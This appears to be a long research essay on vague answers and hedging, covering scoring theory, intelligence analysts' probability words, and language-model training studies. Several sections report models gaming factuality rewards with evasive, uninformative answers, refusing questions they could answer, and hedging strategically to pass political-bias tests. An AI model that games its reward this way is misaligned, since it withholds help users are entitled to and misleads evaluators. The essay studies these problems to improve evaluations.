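To penalize vague answers, a developer needs a way to measure their content. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that the content of a statement is what it rules out. "It will rain on Tuesday" rules out a dry Tuesday, while "it will rain or stay dry" rules out nothing. "It might rain" means only that the evidence doesn't exclude rain, so it doesn't rule out either outcome.

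Making a claim less specific never makes it less probable. A landing on Mars by 2030 implies a landing by 2050, which implies a landing someday, so each claim is at least as probable as the one before. A model that earns points only for true statements does best with the last claim. A coherence check doesn't directly favor any of the three, but the vaguest is the least likely to conflict with another answer.

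The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in *Gambling with Truth* (1967) that people seeking the truth should accept some risk of error to get more informative answers. In a simple version of his rule, an answer's value is the probability that it is true minus q times the share of possibilities it leaves open, where q, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to informativeness. For example, a product will launch in one of four quarters, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

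| Answer | Probability of being true | Share left open | Value, q = 0 | Value, q = 0.4 | Value, q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| First half | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | **0.30** |
| First three quarters | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 | **0.65** | 0.20 |
| Sometime this year | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0.60 | 0 |

If answers are scored only on truth, the best answer is "sometime this year". As q rises, the best answer gets narrower, because it includes a quarter of the year only if that quarter's probability is above q/4. This threshold works like the break-even probability for abstaining, except that the model gives up some precision instead of the whole answer.

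A developer who doesn't know the outcomes can compute only the share left open. Used alone, that measure favors answers that name a single quarter, no matter which one.

### How people choose a grain size

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied the same trade-off for numerical estimates. They told people that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Ninety percent preferred the first, although only the second contains the right answer.

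Their model divides the error by the width of the interval. The midpoint of 140–150 is 145, which is 14 away from the truth, and the width is 10, so the normalized error is 1.4. For 50–300, the midpoint is 175 and the width is 250, so the normalized error is 16/250, or 0.06. The wide estimate is much better on this measure, so the model also adds a penalty for width. If that penalty is α times the natural logarithm of the width, the total is 1.4 + 2.3α for the narrow estimate and 0.06 + 5.5α for the wide one. A lower total is better, so the narrow estimate is better for anyone whose α is above about 0.42.

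The formula also tells a forecaster which width to choose. The expected cost is lowest when the width equals the expected error divided by α. Someone who expects to be off by 20 should therefore give an interval 20 wide if α is 1, and 40 wide if α is 0.5. People who know less should give wider intervals, but they gain nothing by making them wider than that. (With α at 1, the formula is, apart from a constant, the logarithmic score for a forecast shaped like a double exponential distribution.)

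People tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people to answer 42 general-knowledge questions with intervals they were 95% sure contained the answer. Only 43% of the intervals did. The median respondent would have needed intervals 17 times as wide to reach 95%. The widths were still informative, because within each person's answers they correlated with the size of the error at 0.76 on average.

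A hedging model gives answers that are too vague, whereas people tend to give estimates that are too narrow. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people favor precision because listeners reward an informative estimate immediately but find out only later whether it was wrong. In a blog post, Mandelkern and a co-author similarly argue that narrow guesses need not indicate overconfidence, because people are trying to be informative as well as accurate. Training on coherence replaces the immediate reward for being informative with one for avoiding self-contradiction.

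People who know very little about a question can't give an answer that is both informative and likely to be correct. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such respondents often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they could choose any level of precision. They could avoid this conflict when they were allowed to answer "don't know". This is a reason not to penalize both vagueness and abstention, since a model that may do neither has to invent details.

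### Vague probabilities

A grader can score an interval for the number of UN members by comparing it with the true number. With an interval for the probability of an event, the grader has no true probability to compare it with, because the event either happens or doesn't. Statisticians call a forecast imprecise if it gives a lower and an upper probability, such as 0.3 and 0.7, instead of a single one. "It might rain" is roughly an imprecise forecast with a lower probability just above 0 and an upper probability of 1.

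Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proposed a generalized Brier score for imprecise forecasts. They also proved an impossibility result, published in full in 2012. As Konek (2023) states it in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, no scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities can be strictly proper, continuous and real-valued at the same time. This means that if the score is a single number that changes without jumps as the forecast changes, an honest report can't be the only best report for every forecaster.

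A short argument shows this for a yes-or-no event. Each report gets one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If two reports get the same penalty when the event happens, one of them is never worse than the other. Someone whose honest report is the other one can then do at least as well by giving the first, so honesty isn't strictly best for them. To avoid this, every report needs a different penalty for the case where the event happens. But a report consists of two numbers, the lower and upper probabilities, and no continuous function can assign a different single number to every point in a two-dimensional area.

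Precise probabilities also lie on a line, so the Brier score avoids this problem. James Joyce holds both that accuracy determines which beliefs are rational and that beliefs may be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he has to give up one of these views.

There are ways around the theorem. Konek requires only that, for any coherent imprecise forecast, there is some score under which no other forecast dominates it. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) drops the assumption that the score is deterministic. The person who will use the forecast first announces how they turn an interval into one number, for example by averaging its ends, and the forecaster uses the same method to settle their own indecision. If the user always averaged, 0.3–0.7 would score the same as 0.5. Choosing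 the method at random, so that the user sometimes takes the lower end, makes the two reports score differently.

A developer who is training a language model can usually avoid all this by asking for a single probability.

### What training for factual accuracy does to detail

The best evidence on vague prose comes from training models to make fewer factual errors, since a model can avoid errors by saying little. This problem was already familiar in 2021, when Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA. They scored each answer separately for truth and informativeness, because an answer like "I have no comment" is uninformative but not false.

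Wang and colleagues trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, to answer long questions. The reward was 1 if the grader found every claim in the answer supported and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 if the answer contained little information. This reward strongly favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is free of errors 36% of the time, and an answer with 5 claims 77% of the time. Cutting 15 claims raises the expected reward by about 0.4, twice the largest possible deduction.

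The models learned to give overly brief or uninformative answers, which Wang and colleagues call an evasive strategy. The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last two columns are calculated from the average number of claims and the share that were correct.

| Benchmark | Answers with no errors | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts Grounding (questions about a supplied text) | 47% to 79% | 7.1 to 3.9 | 1.4 to 0.3 |
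| LongFact (open questions on many topics) | 38% to 73% | 20.3 to 14.3 | 2.3 to 0.4 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 5% to 44% | 4.8 to 6.1 | 11.8 to 1.9 |

On LongFact, training removed about two incorrect claims per answer, but also six correct ones. On FactScore, where most of the model's original claims were wrong, training improved both counts. The first column makes the trained model look better than it is, because a refusal contains no claims and so counts as having no errors. After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the FactScore questions.

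Wang and colleagues compared two other ways to encourage detail. One gave the model a point if a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. The number of claims barely rose, possibly because the judge still marked the original answers down for their errors. The other based the reward on the number of claims relative to the original answer. This produced longer answers, but their accuracy was the lowest of all the variants on all three benchmarks.

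Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, got better results by adding a reward for relevance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of three rewards:

- Precision is F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that a web search supports.
- Detail is the logarithm of 1 + F, times a weight.
- Relevance is 0.1 points if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

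In the results below, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (detail weight 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
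| All three (detail weight 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues report that models trained only for factuality can learn to write much shorter answers. That didn't happen in this comparison, where the number of supported claims rose even when the reward was for precision alone. Instead, the answers got worse because they included facts less relevant to the question. Adding the detail reward produced more facts and higher precision, but an even lower win rate, because many of the extra facts were general statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

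The relevance reward raised the win rate above 50% but made the answers somewhat less detailed. Restoring the detail reward with a small weight recovered some of that detail. At ten times that weight, the model wrote more supported claims than in any other setup, but the irrelevant facts returned.

The precision reward helps explain this, because an extra claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right is higher than the answer's current score. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, that threshold is 0.73. General facts about immigration law meet it more easily than details of one lawyer's career. The detail reward lowers the threshold for every kind of claim, to 0.72 at the small weight and 0.65 at the large one. It also counts claims without measuring what they rule out, so "Wildes was a lawyer" counts as much as "Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation".

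Both groups relied on automatic graders, and Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results. Their win rates depend on how well GPT-4o detects an evasive answer.

### Equally noncommittal answers about politics

AI companies face the same problem when they test for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair ask for the same kind of help, but from opposing political perspectives. One might ask for an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and the other for Republican healthcare policy. A fair model should help both users equally, but two replies can also match because they are equally noncommittal.

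Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* scores hedging and refusal separately from even-handedness. A grader model first decides whether one reply is better or the two are similarly helpful, and the second verdict counts as even-handed. The grader then rates each reply on its own for refusal and for hedging, which Anthropic calls "opposing perspectives". On the hedging scale, 1 means a clear and confident argument, and 5 means caveats dominate so much that a reader can hardly find a position. The published percentages are based on how likely the grader is to give a 4 or a 5.

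| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic measures hedging but treats more of it as better. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the chart of opposing perspectives is captioned "Higher is better". Acknowledging counterarguments is often a virtue, but the measure counts replies rated 4 or 5, the most hedged on the scale. A model that heavily hedged every argument would get a perfect score for opposing perspectives and could also get one for even-handedness. The refusal score might not reveal the problem either, because under the grading instructions, caveats don't make a reply less compliant.

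The refusal score does detect cruder evasion. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the improvement didn't come from refusing both sides more often.

The choice of grader also affects whether a pair of replies passes when only one is vague. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded those pairs as uneven. A pair in which both replies were that vague would have been even.

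OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. Its grader penalizes five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without a valid reason. Hedging isn't on the list. A short reply that vaguely mentions two sides commits none of the first four faults and isn't clearly a refusal.

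Anthropic could close most of this gap by using ratings it already has to publish the share of pairs that are even-handed, not refused and rated 3 or lower for hedging. It would make sense to report this share separately for each type of task, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay should get one, while a user who asks for the model's opinion on abortion may reasonably get both sides.

### Three remedies

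**Forced choice** removes all four devices because the model has to answer "yes" or "no" or give a probability. The model can still answer 0.5 every time, but a proper scoring rule can penalize that where outcomes are available. But forced answers may not reflect how the model normally writes. OpenAI objects to multiple-choice tests of political bias because they cover only a narrow part of everyday use. A comment in the forum discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* adds that a score in the exact middle could come from varied opinions that average out or from consistent centrism.

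With **required resolution criteria**, the model can write prose but must state a date, a threshold and a source that will settle the question. This fixes the answers about house prices without requiring any outcomes. It doesn't fix "people might land on Mars by December 31, 2030, according to NASA", which has a date and a source but can't turn out false. A better requirement is that the answer rule out at least one of "yes" and "no". "It might rain" is compatible with both rain and no rain, "single digits" with both 4% and 6%, and a list of arguments on both sides with a bill either passing or failing. A grader can apply this test before anyone knows the outcome. Numerical probabilities such as "60% likely" are also compatible with both outcomes, but they should be exempt because a coherence check can test them directly.

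**Specificity rewards** are the riskiest of the three. Wang and colleagues' models became less accurate when they were rewarded for the number of claims they made, and Chen and colleagues' model gave less relevant answers when the reward for detail was large, even though graders in both experiments could check claims against evidence. Graders can't yet check claims about 2028. On such questions, a specificity reward acts like a confidence term, so a model scores highest by giving an exact date for the first human landing on Mars, even if it has no basis for choosing one.

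## Vague probability words in intelligence analysis and punditry

Intelligence analysts and pundits chose between vague and exact forecasts long before language models existed. Some later had to put numbers on their forecasts, and researchers compared those numbers with what happened.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that had produced the estimate, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The planning staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

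In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled asking the other board members what they had meant by the sentence. One had meant odds of about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest something in between. The sentence had in effect passed a coherence check, since every member had approved the same words. It came from the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether they had really agreed on the earlier ones either.

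Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the words fixed meanings. They first listed eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from five numbers and found a phrase for each. The table shows their ranges beside the current American ones.

| Kent's phrase | Kent's range | Nearest current terms | Current range |
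| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 87–99% | almost certain; very likely | 95–99%; 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | unlikely | 20–45% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | very unlikely; almost no chance | 5–20%; 1–5% |

Kent reserved the word "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. He said analysts should never modify it, because readers of a phrase like "serious possibility" would infer odds that the analyst hadn't stated.

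Some colleagues laughed at the table. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that writing about an uncertain future could convey only a general impression, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. According to an editor's note to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify such judgments did not prevail.

### The current American standard

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set the current probability ranges in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of seven terms. "Likely" in one set and "probable" in the other both mean 55–80%. ODNI also tells analysts to be clear about timing and not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

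This would have prevented the confusion over Yugoslavia, but "likely" still covers everything from barely better than a coin toss to odds of four to one. Analysts may also state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood. ODNI doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence.

The largest gap is that ODNI doesn't require anyone to record outcomes and score the forecasts. It does require agencies to review reports against its standards, which include internal consistency and an explanation of how the main judgments compare with earlier ones. An analyst who writes "roughly even chance" every time would have little trouble passing these coherence checks.

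### Why a vague forecast is safe

Suppose a pundit writes, "All else equal, the new tariffs could cause a serious recession." Nothing that happens afterwards can prove this wrong:

1. If a recession comes, the pundit predicted it. If none comes, the pundit said only that it *could*.
2. If growth merely slows, the pundit can decide whether that counts, because "serious recession" has no threshold.
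3. If nothing has happened after three years, the recession may still be on its way, because the forecast had no date.
4. If the pundit has to admit that no recession is coming, all else was not equal, because it never is.

A pundit could replace a vague forecast with a 60% chance that output will fall for two quarters in a row before the end of 2027. One such forecast can't be proved wrong either, but anyone can score it and average the score with those of the pundit's other forecasts. A bad average would hurt the pundit's reputation. A vague forecast avoids that risk, whatever the pundit believes, so a pundit who cares mainly about reputation should prefer it.

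*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. It also describes two standard defenses of a failed forecast, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock called vagueness "an essential survival skill" for pundits. He conceded that vague pundits may be behaving rationally, since the world will often surprise them and they need to keep their followers.

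For a study published in 2005, Tetlock got 284 experts to make about 29,000 predictions with explicit probabilities. He had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part. The experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models, which suggests that vague wording in public debate may conceal overconfidence as well as ignorance.

*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) notes that analysts usually get more blame for failing to predict a major event than for predicting one that doesn't happen. This gives them a reason to exaggerate dangers rather than move their estimates toward 0.5. Calling an attack a "serious possibility" is safer still, because it counts as a warning if the attack comes but doesn't commit them to saying that it will.

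### Other reasons for vague words

Self-protection isn't the only explanation, and in any one report it's hard to tell from the others.

Sometimes analysts can't estimate the odds, for example because a foreign government hasn't yet decided what to do. Kent thought "possible" was the honest word for such cases. He also complained that analysts weren't free to write that an estimate was impossible, because officials would ask what they were paid for or threaten to go to someone less expert. Analysts instead gave vaguer answers, piling up "ifs" without saying how likely each one was. A grader that counts abstentions as failures creates a similar incentive.

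Readers may also be content with vague probability words. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 readers and producers of intelligence. They were mostly satisfied with terms like "probably", although they knew that the terms didn't mean the same thing to everyone.

Others worry about false precision, a concern an analyst could have without fearing blame. Mark Lowenthal, in a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance beyond greater conviction. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the main American estimates, said in 2007 that exact numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

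### What readers take the words to mean

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports an early survey of 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, who generally agreed about what "probable" and its near-synonyms meant but disagreed widely about other terms, especially "possible". Similarly, in Tetlock's slides, *How much better can we get*, "probable" has a narrower range (0.55 to 0.90) than "distinct possibility" (0.21 to 0.84) or "it could happen" (0.02 to 0.56).

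These differences can matter a great deal. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

Readers may also fill in a vague report with their own opinions. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* discusses an experiment in which people read intelligence reports and stated the probabilities the reports implied. According to the paper, those figures correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts. If readers see their own view in a vague forecast, they have little reason to complain about it, which may be part of why so many were satisfied with words.

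### How much accuracy coarse words lose

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested the false-precision objection using 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider range, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and measured how much worse the Brier score became.

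They tried ODNI's seven ranges, three equal ranges (for low, moderate and high confidence) and two ranges (for phrases like "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not).

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | ODNI's seven ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
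| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The last row exaggerates the losses because the figures average each question's percentage change, which can be enormous when the original score was close to zero. If someone gives a probability of 0.02 to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to 0.25 raises the squared error from 0.0004 to 0.0625, about 156-fold. The superforecasters' median losses were 1.7%, 54.7% and 141.7%.

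For most forecasters, replacing numerical probabilities with ODNI's seven terms loses very little information if everyone takes each term to mean the middle of its range. Real readers don't interpret the terms that way, so the actual loss is probably larger. The big losses come from phrases that indicate only whether the analyst puts the probability above or below 50%.

The results also show that the distinction Lowenthal asked about, between 6-in-10 and 7-in-10, carried some information. Rounding all forecasts between 57% and 71% to a single value made their Brier scores 2.3% worse on average, and 7.0% worse for superforecasters.

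Critics also object that numbers encourage overconfidence, and the data partly support them. Rounding forecasts within about 14 percentage points of 0% or 100% slightly improved their average logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident errors. But rounding made superforecasters' extreme forecasts worse, and an agency worried about its other forecasters could forbid forecasts above 95% or below 5% and still use numbers.

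### Canadian analysts who used numbers

The volunteers had little to lose from a bad forecast. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 15 professional analysts in a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. Internal versions of the unit's reports included probabilities on a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10, but the finished reports left the probabilities out. Outside experts determined what had happened.

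Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. They removed 76% of the uncertainty, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's 2005 study.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as in *AIA Forecaster*. Their probabilities were closer to 0.5 than their record justified. Mandel and Barnes corrected this by multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by 2.2, which turns 0.75 into about 0.92. This reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

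Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think that analysts who must defend their work to skeptical managers and officials become more cautious. They doubt that the analysts were merely avoiding commitment, because few forecasts gave probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the analysts could also play it safe by being vague. Of 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 372 had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might". Another 381 had a number but described the event too loosely for the experts to judge the outcome clearly. About a third of the forecasts therefore could not be scored properly, and an analyst who was unsure could have written "could" instead of choosing 0.5. Counting the "could" and "might" forecasts as 0.5 raised the average Brier score to 0.097,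 which is still good.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest that the analysts' caution may have had little to do with blame. Of the Canadian forecasts, 96% concerned events less than a year away, and more than half scored 0 or 0.01, so most of the questions may have been easy. People tend to be underconfident on easy questions. Mandel and Barnes anticipated this objection, noting that the harder questions showed more underconfidence. But the experts rated difficulty after the events, and even the "harder" questions may have been fairly easy.

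Mandel and Barnes (2017) again found good calibration and underconfidence in a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*. Only 2,013 of its 3,622 forecasts could be coded.

### Do numbers cure hedging?

Numbers remove the ambiguity of "serious possibility", but a forecaster can still avoid committing by writing 50%. Switching to numbers achieves little without scoring, as the US Defense Intelligence Agency found. In January 1976, it began adding percentages to the judgments in some of its reports. It then surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages. The agency extended them to all major judgments in one series of reports, but the practice faded within a few years.

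Marchio attributes this mainly to the departure of the officials who had pushed for it. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote such reports, also blamed poor training and the failure to consistently track whether judgments were accurate. Without such records, an analyst who always wrote 50% would have looked no worse than one who gave probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

The forecasts that Friedman and colleagues analyzed came from a tournament in which research teams competed for the best Brier score. The US intelligence research agency that ran it set questions with clear criteria and deadlines. The winning team's best methods for combining forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Its individual forecasters showed little overconfidence, about as much as weather forecasters do.

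Tetlock's anonymous experts also gave numerical probabilities, but their scores had no consequences for them, and they were overconfident. The Canadian analysts, who gave numbers without regular feedback on their accuracy, were underconfident. This pattern suggests that scoring forecasts against outcomes matters more than expressing them as numbers, and that scoring corrects both overconfidence and underconfidence, as a proper scoring rule should.

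The comparison isn't clean, though, because the tournament's questions were about nearer-term events than many of Tetlock's, and its winning team also trained some forecasters and put some in teams. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy by about 10%. The winning team assigned both at random, but it had no group that gave numbers without being scored.

Critics of scoring point out that most tournament questions closed within a few months (the average forecast came 76 days before the end), so the results are weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead. This is probably the strongest objection, because Tetlock's experts did badly on distant events, and the outcomes of those events come too late for anyone to learn much from them.

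Tetlock and Mellers also object that the Brier score treats missing a war and falsely predicting one as equally bad. An analyst could get the best score in a tournament while being wrong only about World War III. An agency can partly fix this by giving important questions more weight. Analysts will still get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, as long as the weight doesn't depend on the forecast or the outcome. Officials can then decide that a 10% chance of war is enough to act on, without the analyst having to exaggerate it to 40%.

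### How language models use probability words

Language models now turn numerical predictions into words for people who may not understand statistics. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested nine models on this task in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave each model 100 numbers representing a predictive system's estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

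Consistency was how often a model chose the same word when given the same input ten times. The calibration score measured whether stronger words went with higher numbers, and penalized models for leaving some words unused.

| Model | Consistency, likelihood | Calibration, likelihood | Consistency, certainty | Calibration, certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
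| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent on both tasks but well calibrated on only one. All nine models relied on a few moderate phrases to describe certainty, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choices more random, slightly improved most models' calibration but made them less consistent.

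The low certainty scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. A model that used only three of the seven words, always in the right order, would score at most 0.56 because of the penalty. The predictions in the test were also all fairly precise, with standard deviations of about 7 percentage points or less, so "completely uncertain" would have described any of them poorly. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

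Giving the models the exact figures for each prediction didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be matching numbers to words. That may be why GPT-5.4 did so much better on likelihood. Experts have published numerical ranges for words like "very likely", and GPT-5.4's choices were on average within 8 percentage points of the midpoints. "Somewhat certain" has no such agreed meaning, much like the confidence levels that ODNI left undefined.

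## Telling honest uncertainty from strategic hedging

When a Canadian analyst wrote "could" instead of a number, nobody could tell from the report whether the analyst was unsure or playing it safe. A developer has the same problem when a language model answers 0.5. But the developer can ask the model the same question 32 times without it remembering its earlier answers, or prevent it from saying "I don't know", which a manager can't do with an analyst.

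A hedge is honest if it matches the model's own belief, and strategic if it is less committed than that belief because hedging earns more reward. "Belief" here means the probability that guides the model's choices when only accuracy matters.

Calling a hedge strategic means claiming that the model's belief is more definite than its answer, and that a different reward would have changed the answer without changing the belief. Neither claim implies that the model plans anything. If training rewarded noncommittal answers until they became automatic, those answers are still strategic hedges.

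### Three hard cases

A model that says "I don't know" may have lost knowledge it once had. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. In four runs, the answer key wrongly rejected so many of Qwen's right answers that Qwen came to say "I don't know" to everything. When the researchers blocked those words, Qwen answered 4% of new questions correctly, compared with 26% before training.

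Most of these refusals are honest by the definition above, even though the reward caused them, because the model no longer had an answer to withhold. (The damage may partly be to its ability to answer at all, since 45% of the forced attempts produced no answer.)

**Hedging from habit**

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing. They didn't state a payoff or ask the models how confident they were. The models used hedges such as "I think" or "might" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A randomly chosen wrong answer sounded less certain than a randomly chosen right one only 56% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% expected by chance.

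A hedge that understates what the model believes isn't honest. If the model picked up the habit of hedging by imitating human writing, the hedge isn't strategic either, because no reward explains the understatement. If earlier training rewarded cautious wording, the hedge is strategic even though the model is no longer being scored.

Sadi and colleagues compared hedges with the truth, not with the models' beliefs, so their results can't distinguish honest uncertainty from strategic hedging. An honest model would show the same pattern if it were about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The coding of hedges was also rough. The two raters agreed only moderately until they reread the definitions and scored the answers again, and they put "likely" in the same category as a plain statement.

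**A model with no stable belief.** Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had another model rate how decisive each step of a model's written reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. They also estimated the model's confidence in each step in three ways. For a small DeepSeek model on olympiad mathematics problems, the averages were:

| Measure | Average |
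| --- | --- |
| Decisiveness of the wording | 0.83 |
| Confidence, from hidden states and token probabilities | 0.76 |
| Confidence, from the spread of next-token probabilities | 0.91 |
| Confidence, from restarting the model at each step ten times | 0.73 |

The model hedged too much by the 0.91 estimate and sounded too sure by the other two. The scales aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers got the 0.91 by dividing a raw number by 8. But if every reasonable way of measuring a belief gives a different number, there may be no fact about whether the answer is less committed than the belief. A developer can still check whether the reward changed the answers.

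### Why one answer can't settle it

Suppose a model with belief b reports 0.5 + k(b − 0.5), where k is 1 if the model is honest and less than 1 if it hedges. A report of 0.6 could then come from an honest model with a belief of 0.6, a model with k = 0.5 and a belief of 0.7, or a model with k = 0.25 and a belief of 0.9. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because each new question adds another unknown belief.

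Outcomes are of limited help in telling hedging from honest uncertainty. If 80% of the claims that a model rates at 0.6 turn out to be true, the model may have believed each was 80% likely and hedged, or it may have believed each was 60% likely and been underconfident. The same ambiguity arose with the Canadian analysts.

A test can distinguish honest uncertainty from strategic hedging only if it changes something other than the question, such as the permitted answers or the reward, or uses information from outside the answer. Five such tests are in use, and each can give misleading results.

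### Forcing an answer

The most direct test is to force the model to answer. The developer demands a yes or a no, or blocks the words the model would use to refuse, and compares the accuracy of the forced answers with chance. A model that is hedging strategically should do much better than chance.

Yue and Vance ran this test on models that had learned from a judge to abstain. The judge was another language model that decided whether an answer was right without seeing the answer key. They made the judges strict to teach abstention. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. These judges doubted right answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve right answers of this kind in Llama's training set. Llama then refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known before training,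 on questions it had never seen in training.

The researchers then blocked the start of each refusal and let the model try again, for up to five rounds.

| Questions the trained model refused | Forced answer right | Right before training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, former-state capitals it had known (four strict judges) | 95% | 100% |
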